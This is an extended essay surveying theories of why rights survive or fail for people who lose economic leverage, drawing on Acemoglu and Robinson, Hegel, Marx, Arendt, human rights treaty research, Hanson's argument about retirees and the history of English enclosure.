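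The sociologist Stanislav Andreski set out the classic theory about soldiers in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He defined the military participation ratio as the share of a population that the state uses for war. He argued that elite privileges tend to shrink when this ratio is high, because rulers depend on more people, and to grow when a small, well-equipped force can do the fighting. If he was right, a new weapon could change ordinary people's standing even if their politics stayed the same.

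A ruler can conscript people without giving them anything, which is an obvious difficulty for this view. The tsars, for example, filled large armies with serfs. Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni offer a partial answer in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008). They argue that a mass army fights well only if its soldiers try hard, and officers cannot easily force them to. The elite can promise soldiers a share of the country's income after the war, but it may have no reason to keep that promise once it no longer needs them. Treisman lists the paper among the main explanations of why rulers democratise in *Democracy by Mistake* (2020).

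In their model, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's, the elite gives people the vote when it cannot make them believe its promises. This is most likely when the danger from abroad is moderate. If the danger is slight, the elite doesn't need to offer anything, and if it is very great, people can trust the elite to keep its promises because it will soon need soldiers again.

### Elites who care only about income

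The elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model cares only about income, so if it gives up power, it must be acting out of fear. The model can therefore show that fear would be enough to produce reform, but not that conviction played no part.

In their 2006 chapter, Acemoglu and Robinson say that adding ideological preferences does not change their conclusions unless those preferences become overriding. This seems too strong when nobody can revolt. Suppose there are four poor people for every rich one, and well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so extra income matters less to richer people. A rich person would then choose to pay some transfers, even under no threat, if she gave each poor person's well-being more than a sixth of the weight she gave her own. That weight reflects considerable concern for strangers, but it is far short of an overriding ideology.

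Acemoglu and Robinson have a better argument from timing. The ideas of Rousseau and Paine had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Sweden and Germany became democracies long after Britain and France had begun to widen the franchise. This is good evidence that ideas alone were not enough to bring democracy. But ideas may still have affected whether the threat of revolution worked. If ministers were ashamed to have crowds shot, or soldiers refused to shoot, repression would be harder for the elite, and in a model that includes only that difficulty, the reform would look like self-interest.

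Reformers' statements at the time do not settle the matter either. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the British reform bill of 1831, as saying, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misinterpret Grey's statements and that the statements do not support their thesis.

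Acemoglu and Robinson argue that values counted for more in women's suffrage because women's votes did little to shift income from rich to poor, so the elite had less to lose. If that is right, conviction may be enough to win a right when the people granting it give up little.

### Power in law and power in fact

The theory is better at explaining why rights begin than why they last. The 2000 model assumes rather than explains that the vote lasts. The Academy defends this assumption by pointing out that voters gain more control over the army, and that all 27 countries that one dataset classes as democracies in 1920 were also democracies in 2020. But Germany, a democracy in both years, was a Nazi dictatorship for twelve years in between. Acemoglu and Robinson's own 2001 model allows the elite to take power back in a coup. The commitment problem is then reversed, because a poor majority cannot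 credibly promise to keep taxes low.

Their later work relies more on the distinction between power in law (de jure) and power in fact (de facto). Acemoglu describes democratisation as a way for people to turn de facto power, which may be brief, into de jure power, which usually lasts longer. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), Acemoglu and Robinson ask what happens if the elite responds by building up its own de facto power.

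The elite in this model is a group of M landowners who want to keep wages down. Each spends money on de facto power, for instance by bribing politicians or hiring armed men, and each unit of spending adds φ to the group's strength. The citizens' strength is ω, a random amount that reflects how well they organise, plus η if the country is a democracy. The stronger side decides how the labour market will work and whether the country will be a democracy next year.

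In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, landowners spend money on de facto power until another unit would cost more than it gained them. When citizens have the vote, each landowner spends η/(φM) more, where η is the power the vote gives citizens, φ is the power each unit of spending buys, and M is the number of landowners. With five landowners, a φ of 1 and an η of 10, each spends an extra 2, and the total of 10 exactly offsets the citizens' advantage. The landowners are then as likely to get their way as they were before democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson call a democracy in which the elite still chooses the economic rules a "captured democracy". The offset is only partial if democracy also makes de facto power harder to buy, and under some conditions democracy can become permanent.

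Their main historical example is the American South, where planters kept labour cheap after emancipation by restricting workers' movement, disfranchising them and using violence. Votes can achieve little even when officials count them honestly. Acemoglu cites research by Anderson, François and Kotwal on villages in the Indian state of Maharashtra, where elections are free and fraud is rare. Landowners from the leading caste still dominate local politics in many villages, and those villages have lower wages despite more productive land.

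If citizens' de facto power were always zero, they would have only the advantage that the law gives them. Landowners who could act together would then know exactly how much they had to spend to overcome the vote, and would spend it whenever the gain was larger, but they might never try if they could not agree on how to share the cost. Citizens' legal power could therefore last for some time without any leverage, but only if landowners were divided or had little to gain.

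In this model, the landowners stand to gain cheap labour. An elite with no use for people's labour would have no reason to spend money holding down their wages, but it might still want their land or object to paying for their schools and pensions.

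## The view that people without a place in society lose their rights

Philosophers worried about people whose labour nobody wants long before economists modelled elites and landowners. They disagree about what makes people superfluous. Some blame the ordinary working of a market economy, while others mainly blame governments, which can strip legal protection from even a skilled and healthy person. The difference matters because people can lose their jobs or their citizenship without losing both.

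### Hegel on poverty and the rabble

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, in *Philosophy of Right* (1821), thought a market society owes its members more than safety from theft and assault. People who depend on the market for a living can lose it through no fault of their own, so he wanted the public authorities to treat each person's livelihood and welfare as a right. He argued that nobody can claim a right against nature, but that within a society poverty becomes a wrong one class does to another.

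Hegel also thought that such a society would keep producing poor people. "Despite an excess of wealth, civil society is not wealthy enough" to prevent poverty, he wrote, in a passage that Anderson treats as the centre of the problem in *Hegel's Solution to Poverty*. If the rich or charities support the poor, the poor live without working and lose the self-respect that comes from earning a living. If the state gives them work, they add to the output of an economy that already makes more than it can sell. Hegel's evidence came from Britain, where heavy poor rates and lavish private charity had not ended poverty. He expected rich societies to look for markets abroad and send settlers to colonies.

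In Hegel's view, poor people become what he called a rabble only when they also lose their sense of right and wrong and their pride in supporting themselves, and come to resent the rich and the government. By then they have usually lost most of what society offers, including education, medical care and practical access to the courts. Heisenberg (2021) points out in *Hegel and the Problem of Affluence* that Hegel also worried about what great wealth does to the people who have it.

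Anderson argues that Hegel did have a solution, which was to bring ethical standards back into economic life, especially consumption. One institution Hegel hoped would help was the corporation, an officially recognised trade association. A member who fell on hard times could accept its help without humiliation, because he received it as a member. But day labourers did not belong to corporations, so this protection did not cover many of the people most likely to need it.

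### Marx's surplus workers are useful to employers

Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), called unemployed and half-employed workers a "relative surplus population". He meant that they were surplus relative to employers' demand for labour, whereas Thomas Malthus and his followers thought there were too many people for the food supply. Marx gave an example of how demand for labour falls behind as an economy grows. A capitalist starts with £6,000 and spends half of it on wages. As machinery improves, the share spent on wages falls to a fifth. By the time the capital has tripled to £18,000, the wage bill, and with it the demand for labour, has risen only 20 percent, from £3,000 to £3,600.

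Unemployed workers are still useful to employers, who can hire them quickly when trade picks up. Marx called them an industrial reserve army for this reason. They also hold wages down, since anyone who asks for more knows that an unemployed person would do the job for less. People in work accept longer hours for the same reason, so employers need fewer of them. The reserve therefore has little leverage itself and reduces the leverage of employed workers. Marx observed that employers protested loudly when trade unions tried to organise the employed and the unemployed together.

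Paupers were the lowest layer of this population. Marx noted that the number of able-bodied paupers in England rose in every crisis and fell in every recovery, and that employers took on pauper children in large numbers in boom years such as 1860. But he also listed old people, widows, the sick and people maimed by machines, most of whom would never work again. He counted their support among the overheads of capitalism, and said that capitalists passed most of the cost to workers and the lower middle class. His theory explains why employers would want a reserve of healthy workers, but it does much less to explain why anyone kept paying to support people who could no longer work.

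### Workers whom nobody calls back

The idea of a reserve army of labor assumes that employers sometimes hire from it. In the 1960s some American writers argued that employers would soon stop hiring Black workers. James Boggs, who worked in Detroit car plants, wrote in *The Negro and Cybernation* (1966) that Black Americans had been given the dirty and menial jobs that white workers refused or had abandoned, and that computer-controlled machinery was now eliminating those jobs.

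In *Who Needs the Negro?* (1970), the sociologist Sidney Willhelm argued that white Americans had exploited Black people because they needed their labour, and that automation was making that labour useless to them. He cited as a precedent the treatment of American Indians, whose land the settlers had wanted far more than their work. In the subtitle of a later article, *The Economic Demise of Blacks in America* (1986), he asked whether that demise was "A Prelude to Genocide?"

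Similar predictions date back at least to the eve of the Civil War, when Thomas Ewbank, a former US commissioner of patents, argued that machines would replace enslaved labour. In the car plants of the 1950s and 1960s, what managers called automation often meant fewer people working faster, and early office automation increased the number of clerks. Willhelm's forecast about rights also looks wrong so far. Black Southerners won the protection of the Voting Rights Act in 1965, while machines were replacing them in the cotton fields. But the following decades fell far short of the law's promise, as unemployment stayed high and the imprisonment of Black men rose steeply.

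Zygmunt Bauman, a Polish-born sociologist, made a similar argument about the whole world in *Wasted Lives* (2004). He observed that calling people unemployed implies they will work again, while calling them redundant implies they have nothing to go back to. For centuries Europe shipped its redundant people to colonies. Now that modern economies cover the planet, they all produce redundant people and have nowhere to send them. Bauman's idea is hard to test because he groups together refugees, slum dwellers and laid-off workers, whom governments treat very differently.

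In *To Make Live or Let Die?* (2010), the anthropologist Tania Murray Li writes about rural people in Asia who lose their farms to plantations, mines and other projects that offer them few jobs. She doubts that they serve capital as a reserve of labour, since there are far more of them than would be needed to keep wages low. But she does not conclude that governments will let them die. Some governments do very little, while others have set up serious programmes under pressure from social movements and their allies. India, for example, passed a law in 2005 that promised every rural household a hundred days of paid work a year. If Li is right, we can't predict what will happen to people just from knowing that an economy has no use for them.

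### What stateless people lost, according to Arendt

Arendt started from people whom governments had cast out, and she was one of them. She was stateless from 1933, when she fled Nazi Germany, until she became an American citizen in 1951 (Borren 2010, *Amor mundi*). Her best-known treatment of the subject is *The Decline of the Nation-State*, the ninth chapter of *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, where she describes what people lost when they had no government and could rely only on the supposedly universal rights of man.

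People without a place in society first lost their homes. Armies and rulers had driven people out throughout history, but the exiles could usually settle elsewhere. After the First World War, new exiles could not, although there was plenty of land. Arendt called this "a problem not of space but of political organization". Every territory now belonged to a state, and the states would not take the exiles in.

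Stateless people also lost the protection of a government, wherever they went. Treaties between the two countries still cover a citizen who travels abroad. Arendt pointed out that stateless people in the Second World War were worse off than enemy aliens, whose governments could still protect them indirectly through international agreements. The old custom of asylum did not replace this protection. It had worked for small numbers of people whose governments persecuted them for what they had done or believed, but most of the new refugees had done nothing and were persecuted for having been born into the wrong race or class.

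Arendt thought the most fundamental loss was that of a place in the world where a person's opinions matter and actions have effects. A refugee in an internment camp might have enough to eat, and might speak more freely than the citizen of a dictatorship, but no one had to take any notice of what the refugee said. Cartland (1992), in *Hannah Arendt and Human Rights*, writes that stateless people's words and movements had no consequences for anyone but themselves. A burglar was better off in this respect, because the law treated him according to what he had done, and even in jail he had a right to be where he was. A stateless person could therefore gain legal standing by committing a crime.

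Arendt argued that refugees who were given food and shelter still had no right to them. "The prolongation of their lives is due to charity and not to right," she wrote, because no law could force any nation to feed them. Their position is very close to that of Hume's imaginary creatures, who keep their possessions only by permission. But Hume's creatures are weak by nature, while many of Arendt's refugees were educated and capable people whom governments had made helpless.

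Arendt concluded that one right must come before the others, which she called the "right to have rights". She explained it as living "in a framework where one is judged by one's actions and opinions", together with a right to belong to some organised community. She thought people had not noticed this right until millions lost it and could not get it back. *Hegel, Human Rights, and Political Membership* (2013) traces the phrase back to Hegel, who used it similarly, about people in modern society who lacked the rights they needed to count as persons.

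Arendt then compared stateless people with slaves. Even slaves, she wrote in *The Decline of the Nation-State*, belonged to some sort of human community, because others needed and exploited their labour, and this "kept them within the pale of humanity". She called slavery a crime against humanity in the same passage, but argued that slaves had a recognised, though terrible, place in society, which stateless people lacked. Having a place is still much less than having rights protection. A slave's labour gave an owner a reason to keep the slave alive and at work, but the slave had almost nothing to rely on in law.

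### Superfluous people in the camps

In her chapter on the concentration camps, Arendt again compared people without rights to slaves. Killing a slave cost the owner money, but a camp inmate had no price because the guards could always get another. Inmates did work, especially when Germany and the Soviet Union were short of labour, but she argued that others could have done the same work better and more cheaply. During the war, the Nazis used scarce building materials to set up death camps and scarce trains to carry millions of people to them. She took this as proof that the camps did not exist for profit.

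This argument is stronger for Germany than for the Soviet Union. Soviet prisoners mined gold and cut timber in remote places where few free workers would go, and the archives that opened after Arendt wrote contain much evidence that officials were concerned with output. Arendt probably underestimated how much Soviet officials wanted the labour. This does not support the idea that usefulness protects people, because the prisoners whose work the officials wanted also died in very large numbers.

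She argued that total domination first requires killing "the juridical person", meaning a person's standing as someone whom the law treats according to what they have done. The Nazis took away Jews' legal status, then isolated them in ghettos and camps, and checked that no country would claim them before starting the gas chambers. Ordinary criminals usually went to a camp after they had finished their prison sentences, so that the camp could never look like the penalty for a specific offence.

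The regime therefore deliberately made people in the camps superfluous. Hegel and Marx had described superfluousness as a by-product of economic growth, but Arendt thought that totalitarian rulers were working towards "a system in which men are superfluous". Mass unemployment had also made millions of people "economically superfluous and socially burdensome", and she believed that this helped to win the public's silent consent to the camps. She warned that totalitarian solutions might remain tempting after totalitarian governments fell, wherever misery seemed impossible to relieve decently.

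### Can excluded people still act?

The French philosopher Jacques Rancière objected in *Who Is the Subject of the Rights of Man?* (2004) that Arendt's description leaves stateless people with very little they can do. He argued that, on her account, the rights of man are either the rights of people who have no rights, which makes those rights empty, or the rights of citizens, who have them already. He thought she had overlooked that people left out of a declaration of rights can point to it, show that it ought to cover them, and act as though it did.

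Rancière's example was Olympe de Gouges, who demanded political rights for women during the French Revolution. Women could not vote, supposedly because they belonged to private life, but a revolutionary court could send them to the guillotine for political offences. Gouges argued that if women could mount the scaffold, they could also mount the speaker's platform. By arguing this publicly, she was already doing what women were legally barred from doing. Rancière also rejected Arendt's remark that nobody even wanted to oppress the stateless, replying that plenty of people did and had laws for doing so.

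Michiel Bot's *The Conditions of 'Savages'?* (2019) discusses a more recent case, We Are Here, a group of refugees in Amsterdam that has campaigned since 2012 against the Dutch state's exclusion of undocumented people. Bot thinks Arendt can help explain such campaigns, but only if readers confront her habit of comparing stateless people to "savages". She sometimes saw that European racism had invented this category, but at other times she treated "savages" as a natural example of people without rights.

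Rancière is right that exclusion does not silence people, and Arendt's picture of complete helplessness is too bleak. But Gouges died on the scaffold in 1793, and French women did not vote until 1945. Arendt's complaint was that nobody has to answer excluded people, not that they cannot speak, and Rancière does not explain when the people in power will answer. Claiming a right can start a campaign that may win over allies with votes or other leverage, but the claim gives no protection in the meantime.

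### What could justify a right to belong

Arendt's phrase also raises a problem about justification. Cartland explains that Arendt saw a practical need for universal rights but thought that rights came from the political life of particular communities. Arendt wrote that "we are not born equal" and held that people become equal when the members of a group decide to guarantee one another equal rights. But if rights come only from such a decision, it is hard to see what complaint a person has when the group excludes them.

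In *The Rights of Others* (2004), the political philosopher Seyla Benhabib points out that the word "right" has two meanings in Arendt's phrase "the right to have rights". The second use refers to legal rights, which fellow citizens hold against one another and against their state. The first must be a moral claim on humanity in general, since it belongs to people who have no state. Arendt never said what this claim rested on. Benhabib bases it on the respect due to any being who can give and ask for reasons. If we owe people reasons that they could accept, we cannot permanently exclude them because of where or to whom they were born. She concludes that states must not strip people of citizenship and must offer immigrants some way of becoming citizens.

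Hann (2016), in *Hannah Arendt*, instead reads the right to have rights as dependent on other people's recognition, as it was for the British philosopher T. H. Green. This may be closer to Arendt, but it brings the difficulty back, because the stateless are the people whom others have refused to recognise. Benhabib's answer seems better on what people owe one another, because it would allow a refugee to say that a state had wronged her even if no state agreed.

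Arendt would still have doubted that this was enough. She wrote that humanity itself ought to guarantee the right to belong, but that "it is by no means certain whether this is possible". She did not think a world government would settle the matter, because she feared that a highly organised and mechanised humanity might one day decide by majority vote that it would be better off without some of its members.

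### Economic use or political membership

Most of Arendt's chapter *The Decline of the Nation-State* suggests that rights depend on political membership, though her remark about slaves can sound as if people are safe while somebody needs their work. She follows that remark by saying that the calamity was the loss of a community "willing and able to guarantee any rights whatsoever". Borren also reads her as putting political membership first. The two ideas often lead to the same prediction, but they differ for two large groups of people.

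| Group | If usefulness protects people | If membership protects people |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens whose work nobody wants | They lose protection | They keep it |
| Non-citizens whose work employers want | They have some protection | They have little |
| Non-citizens whose work nobody wants | They have none | They have none |

Two of Arendt's examples support the view that rights depend on membership in a political community rather than on usefulness. Enemy aliens in wartime were no more useful to the country holding them than stateless people were, yet they got better treatment. European empires wanted the labour of their colonial subjects but, according to Bot's summary of her argument, ruled them by violence and decree rather than by law. If this view is right, workers who lose their jobs to machines are in much less danger of losing their rights than workers who lose their citizenship.

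But membership may protect people only by giving them leverage. The treaties that protected enemy aliens were reciprocal. Britain had a reason to treat interned Germans decently because Germany was holding British prisoners. People with no leverage of their own could thus rely on their state's, while stateless people had no state to rely on. This explains why citizenship is valuable abroad, but not why a government would keep protecting citizens at home when it neither needs nor fears them.

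Arendt did not really answer that question. Her account of equality relies on members of a group deciding to guarantee one another's rights, and they can change their minds. German Jews were citizens when Hitler came to power, and many had jobs, property and medals from the First World War. Their citizenship protected them only until the government decided to take it away.

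## The view that rights can hold without leverage

Many governments go on respecting the rights of people who could do little to resist, even though a government can always stop guaranteeing people's rights, as Germany's did in 1933. The three main explanations are that people may believe violating those rights is wrong, the law may be hard to change, and the powerful may need the same rules for themselves.

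### Conviction

In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), the historian Lynn Hunt partly credits novels with making equal rights seem self-evident to many educated Europeans and Americans in the late eighteenth century. Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740), for example, consists mostly of letters by a servant girl, and readers who followed her thoughts wept over her. Hunt argues that such books taught people to imagine that those of another class or sex had feelings like their own.

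Attitudes to pain changed in the same decades. In 1762 French judges had Jean Calas, a Protestant merchant, tortured and executed for supposedly murdering his son. Voltaire campaigned to clear Calas's name. He first objected to the judges' religious bigotry and attacked torture itself only some years later. In 1780 France stopped torturing suspects to get confessions.

Hunt also argues that rights spread from one excluded group to others, because once a country grants them to one group, it becomes harder to justify denying them to another. When French deputies debated the rights of Protestants in December 1789, they were soon also discussing those of actors, executioners and Jews. In 1791 they gave full citizenship to all French Jews, a small minority who could not have forced them to do it. But France abolished slavery in its colonies only in 1794, after a huge slave revolt in Saint-Domingue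 (now Haiti), and Napoleon restored it in 1802.

The link with novels is hard to prove, and torture had also become less useful to courts. In *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977), the legal historian John Langbein argued that courts had gradually stopped needing confessions because they could impose newer punishments on weaker evidence. If he is right, Europeans turned against judicial torture when they had little to lose by giving it up. Reforms that required sacrifices from the reformers, such as Britain's abolition of the slave trade or laws that require access for disabled people, are better evidence that conviction can protect people who have no leverage.

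Allen Buchanan, one of the philosophers who pressed the vulnerability objection, later wrote *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) with Russell Powell. Evolution seems to have favoured people who cooperated with their own group and distrusted outsiders. Buchanan and Powell ask why many people nevertheless accept duties to foreigners, severely disabled people and even animals, who may never be able to give anything back. They argue that human morality adapts to its surroundings. For most of prehistory, strangers could bring disease, violence and competition for food, and people who see signs of such threats tend to care only about their own group. People who are safe, healthy and fairly prosperous can extend their concern beyond it.

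Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good and warn that people can lose it if conditions get worse. People can also lose it if leaders persuade them that conditions have got worse, for example by describing a minority as vermin or a disease.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, fear plays nearly the opposite role, since it leads the elite to share power. Both theories could be right. A frightened elite may give in to a group it can't defeat while turning on a weaker one. If so, people without leverage would be safest when the elite felt secure, because even a threat from another group could lead it to turn on them.

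### Law that is hard to change

People who believe in a right can also help it outlast them by writing it into law. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, forbids any amendment that would affect its principle of human dignity. Officials' habits also make change harder. A clerk pays a pension because the rules require it, and expects trouble from auditors and courts for refusing. To stop the payments, a government would have to change the rules openly or get many officials to break them together.

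Asylum seekers in Germany have benefited from this kind of protection, although they cannot vote and the law restricts when they may work. The government did not raise their basic cash benefits between 1993 and 2012, while prices rose by more than 30 percent. In 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the payments were plainly too low for a dignified life, and that the state could not keep them low to discourage migration. It ordered higher payments at once, and the authorities paid them. Parliament still has considerable room to limit benefits within such rulings, and in 2024 it extended the period for which new arrivals receive reduced benefits from 18 months to 36.

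Entrenchment makes a right hard to repeal, but officials may still be able to evade it. Alabama's registrars kept Jackson Giles from voting even though the Fifteenth Amendment was still in force. Holmes refused to help Giles partly because he expected Alabama's officials to ignore the court, while the German judges could expect officials to obey them. The wording of a constitution probably matters less than whether officials usually obey judges who rule against them.

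### Whether human rights treaties change behaviour

Human rights treaties test whether law can work with very little force behind it. Simmons (2009) explains in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* that a trade agreement can largely enforce itself, because a country that breaks it can expect its partners to shut out its goods. But a government that tortures its own citizens usually does no direct harm to the other parties to a human rights treaty, so they have little reason to punish it.

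Early results were discouraging. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) studied 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's share of seats in parliament. Controlling for factors such as wealth, war, democracy and each country's record the year before, she tested whether countries behaved better the longer they had belonged to a treaty. No treaty was reliably associated with better practice, and several were associated with worse. Full democracies that ratified did better in some areas, but not on torture. Hathaway suggested that ratification is an easy way for a government to look good, which relieves the pressure on it to change. She could not rule out the alternative explanation that governments with worse records were more likely to ratify.

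Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, in *Justice Lost!* (2007), tested whether repressive governments need more time to change after ratifying a treaty. They used data on 182 states from 1976 to 2003 and a five-point scale of repression based on Amnesty International's annual reports. Among states that already had extensive political imprisonment, or worse, when they ratified, neither the UN Convention against Torture nor the civil and political covenant had a detectable effect at any point in the next fifteen years. The most violent governments had about a 50 percent chance of improving by at least one point on the scale, whether or not they had ratified. Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* (2009), point out that some governments break a treaty in the same year they ratify it, which is hard to explain with theories that governments ratify treaties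 to bind themselves.

These studies rely heavily on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that the people who write the reports have become stricter. They look harder and in more places for abuse, and they count more acts as abuse, so a government could improve and still get the same score. Fariss combined the reports with records of mass killings and political executions, which researchers revise as new evidence appears. He then estimated how well each country treated people in each year from 1949 to 2010 (9,267 country-years), while allowing the strictness of the reports to vary.

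On the new estimates, governments' treatment of people had improved on average, and countries that had ratified the torture convention did better rather than worse. The change from the old result was clear, but the evidence that ratifiers did better was weak. If ratification made no difference, chance alone would produce a result that strong nearly one time in ten. Fariss also did not design the test to show whether the treaty caused the better treatment. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss 2017) found a positive link for UN human rights treaties more generally, using several measures of abuse.

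In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged the 2014 estimates. They replaced all the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and still got the same upward trend. The trend therefore came almost entirely from the decline in mass killing. When they gave all the measures about equal weight, they found no improvement. The decline in mass killing matters enormously, but it can't show whether governments torture fewer prisoners. The average effect of ratifying a treaty is still uncertain, and nothing in these studies suggests that it is large.

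### How treaties might work

Simmons did not expect treaties to help in stable democracies, where people already have most of the rights in a treaty and so have little reason to campaign for them, or in stable dictatorships, where people have strong reasons to campaign but little chance of success. Using statistics and case studies, Simmons found that ratification improved civil and political rights, women's rights, children's rights and freedom from torture, especially in the many countries between the two. A treaty can put an issue on the government's agenda, give people grounds to sue and encourage them to organise. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the torture convention, and later governments used it against him.

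Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, also reports an experiment with opinion leaders in the United States and Colombia. She asked them whether their government should obey limits on psychological abuse of detainees, even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. She told a randomly chosen half that their country had ratified a treaty outlawing such abuse. The results suggested that people who know about a treaty hold their government to it.

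This effect still depends partly on leverage. In Simmons's account, a treaty works mainly because people inside the country can put pressure on the government, and the treaty strengthens their case. People who can't organise would get little from it unless others organised for them. Children don't usually run campaigns, and Simmons still found that treaties improved their rights. But children are an unusually favourable case, because most of them have parents who can vote, work and protest.

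In *Treaties, Tenure, and Torture*, Conrad and Ritter (2013) argue that treaties encourage protest, which can frighten an insecure leader into more repression, but also make courts more effective, so leaders who order abuse are more likely to face lawsuits. They found that the torture convention had no effect under insecure leaders and improved practice under secure ones. This is some of the best evidence that law can restrain rulers who have little to fear from the public, though that restraint still depends on courts that can hold the government to account.

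### Rules that the powerful need for themselves

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks a group may be safe even among people who don't care about it. Retired people own a lot and do little paid work, yet younger people do not kill them and take their savings. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson says this is partly because young people have ties to the old, and partly because robbing the old would threaten a legal and financial order that everyone relies on. In *Retiring Humans*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he recounts giving a talk to about seventy retired people, many of whom believed that only empathy protected them.

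His economic argument goes roughly like this:

1. Retired people hold houses, shares, bonds and pensions under the same laws as everyone else.
2. If the majority seized these, other owners would wonder who was next.
3. They would invest and lend less, hide their wealth and spend more on guarding it.
4. The majority would lose more from this than it gained from the seizure, so it does better to leave retired people alone.

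The argument depends on the strong and the weak living under one law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares living among the strong to retiring in a foreign country. He argues that a retiree should care less about the inhabitants' values than about whether they respect property, and can be most confident if the inhabitants settle disputes with foreigners under the same law they use among themselves. His larger aim is to show how humans might live safely among far more capable machines. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi makes a similar case for giving AIs property rights.

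The majority could instead seize one group's property and keep the law intact for everyone else. One reader of Hanson's blog objected that this would be simple if the victims were easy to tell apart from everyone else. Nazi Germany did something close to it. Ernst Fraenkel, a lawyer of Jewish descent who practised in Berlin until 1938, described the system in *The Dual State* (1941). Ordinary courts went on enforcing contracts and property rights for most Germans, because business needed predictable law, while the regime dealt with Jews and political opponents as it liked. The seizure of Jewish property did not stop German firms from investing, and many of them bought Jewish businesses cheaply.

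Democracies have done this too. In 1942 the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, from their homes on the West Coast into camps. Many lost farms and shops, but other Americans did not conclude that their own property was unsafe.

Seizures sometimes do the damage that Hanson predicts. After Zimbabwe's government backed the takeover of white-owned farms from 2000, farm output fell sharply and investors left. But those farms had produced much of the country's exports, and banks had lent money against the land, so the losses arose partly because the owners were productive and partly because other people had a stake in their property. Seizing the property of someone who produced nothing and owed nobody money would do less damage, so the prospect of damage would protect that person less.

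Retired people are also an unusually safe group. Nearly everyone hopes to retire, so a rule that let people rob retirees would later threaten the robbers themselves. Retired people also vote in large numbers. The examples suggest that a group is in much more danger if outsiders can easily identify its members and never expect to join them.

Even a small risk adds up over time. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) made this point about the machine economy in Hanson's book, where many generations would pass in a single human year. A half-percent chance of seizure in each generation adds up to about 40 percent over a hundred generations. A human group facing the same chance each year would reach that level within about a century. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope".

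Respect for property does not protect a person who owns none, and a public pension may not count as property. Ephram Nestor, who moved to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913, paid Social Security taxes for nineteen years and began drawing his pension in 1955. The next year the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his payments under a 1954 law. The Supreme Court upheld the cutoff by five votes to four in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), ruling that workers have no property right in their future benefits, though other retired Americans went on receiving their pensions.

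## English labourers and paupers during enclosure

Property rights did little for most English farm labourers after 1750, because they owned hardly any property. They lived on wages, on what they could graze or gather on other people's land, and on parish relief when those ran out. Over the next century they lost much of their bargaining power. England's population nearly tripled, from about 6 million to almost 17 million, so farmers had more workers to choose from. Landowners enclosed the commons, and machines took over some of the winter work. Farmers still needed labourers at harvest, but in winter many parishes had more men than jobs.

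### What enclosure took away

Enclosure converted open fields and commons into exclusive private holdings. An essay from the Hoover Institution estimates that more than a third of English parishes still had the older system in 1750. Farmers owned strips of land scattered across a few large fields, and villagers could graze animals there after the harvest. On the common land, they could pasture a cow, cut turf and gorse for fuel, and dig clay and stone. Women and children also gleaned, gathering the grain that harvesters had left behind.

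Enclosing a whole parish once required every landowner's agreement. From about 1750, landowners increasingly used acts of Parliament to overrule objectors. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes how the promoters drafted a bill, posted their petition on the church door for three summer Sundays, and sent Parliament a list of the landowners for and against. Parliament generally wanted the consent of those who owned three-quarters or four-fifths of the land by value. One large owner could therefore outweigh dozens of small ones, and a labourer without land had no say. Commissioners then heard claims and divided up the parish.

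Enclosing cost at least £12 an acre on average, so the owner of a 20-acre farm might owe £240, nearly five times the farm's yearly income. Many small owners probably had to sell. Heldring and colleagues, in a research brief for the Cato Institute (2023), cite a finding that the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure but did not change in unenclosed ones.

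Most historians now think that the enclosure commissioners were honest and careful, though Marx called enclosure robbery. Some families had kept a cow on the common for generations but could not prove a right to do so. Like Hume's imaginary creatures, they had only permission, so the commissioners' honesty did little to help them.

Gleaners lost their legal claim in 1788, when the Court of Common Pleas ruled in *Steel v. Houghton* that nobody had a right to glean at common law. The historian Peter King has found that villagers in many places went on gleaning for decades because farmers had trouble stopping them, so unlike Jackson Giles, they kept much of the right in practice.

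### How much labourers lost

Historians disagree about how many labourers depended on the commons. J. M. Neeson, in *Commoners* (1993), argued that many villagers with little or no land lived partly from the commons, and that enclosure left them dependent on wages. Jane Humphries (1990) pointed out that women and children did much of the grazing and gathering, so enclosure made families rely more on men's earnings.

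In a survey of the English poor laws, the economic historian George Boyer thinks Humphries probably overstated the damage. He cites later research by Leigh Shaw-Taylor and others, which found that only a small share of labourers had common rights and that by 1750 the south-east had little common land open to everyone. Still, a count of legal rights could miss families who used a common because nobody stopped them, and Boyer accepts that labourers who had rights must have suffered.

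Farming became more productive after enclosure, but estimates of the gain vary widely. Robert Allen found wheat yields only 1.9 percent higher in enclosed parishes, while Michael Turner put the gain at about a quarter. A simple comparison can mislead, because parishes that had already enclosed much of their land privately had less reason to go to Parliament. Heldring and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using the element of chance in whether Parliament approved a petition. They predicted whether a parish would enclose from how often nearby parishes' petitions succeeded, since similar groups of MPs would have judged petitions from the same area.

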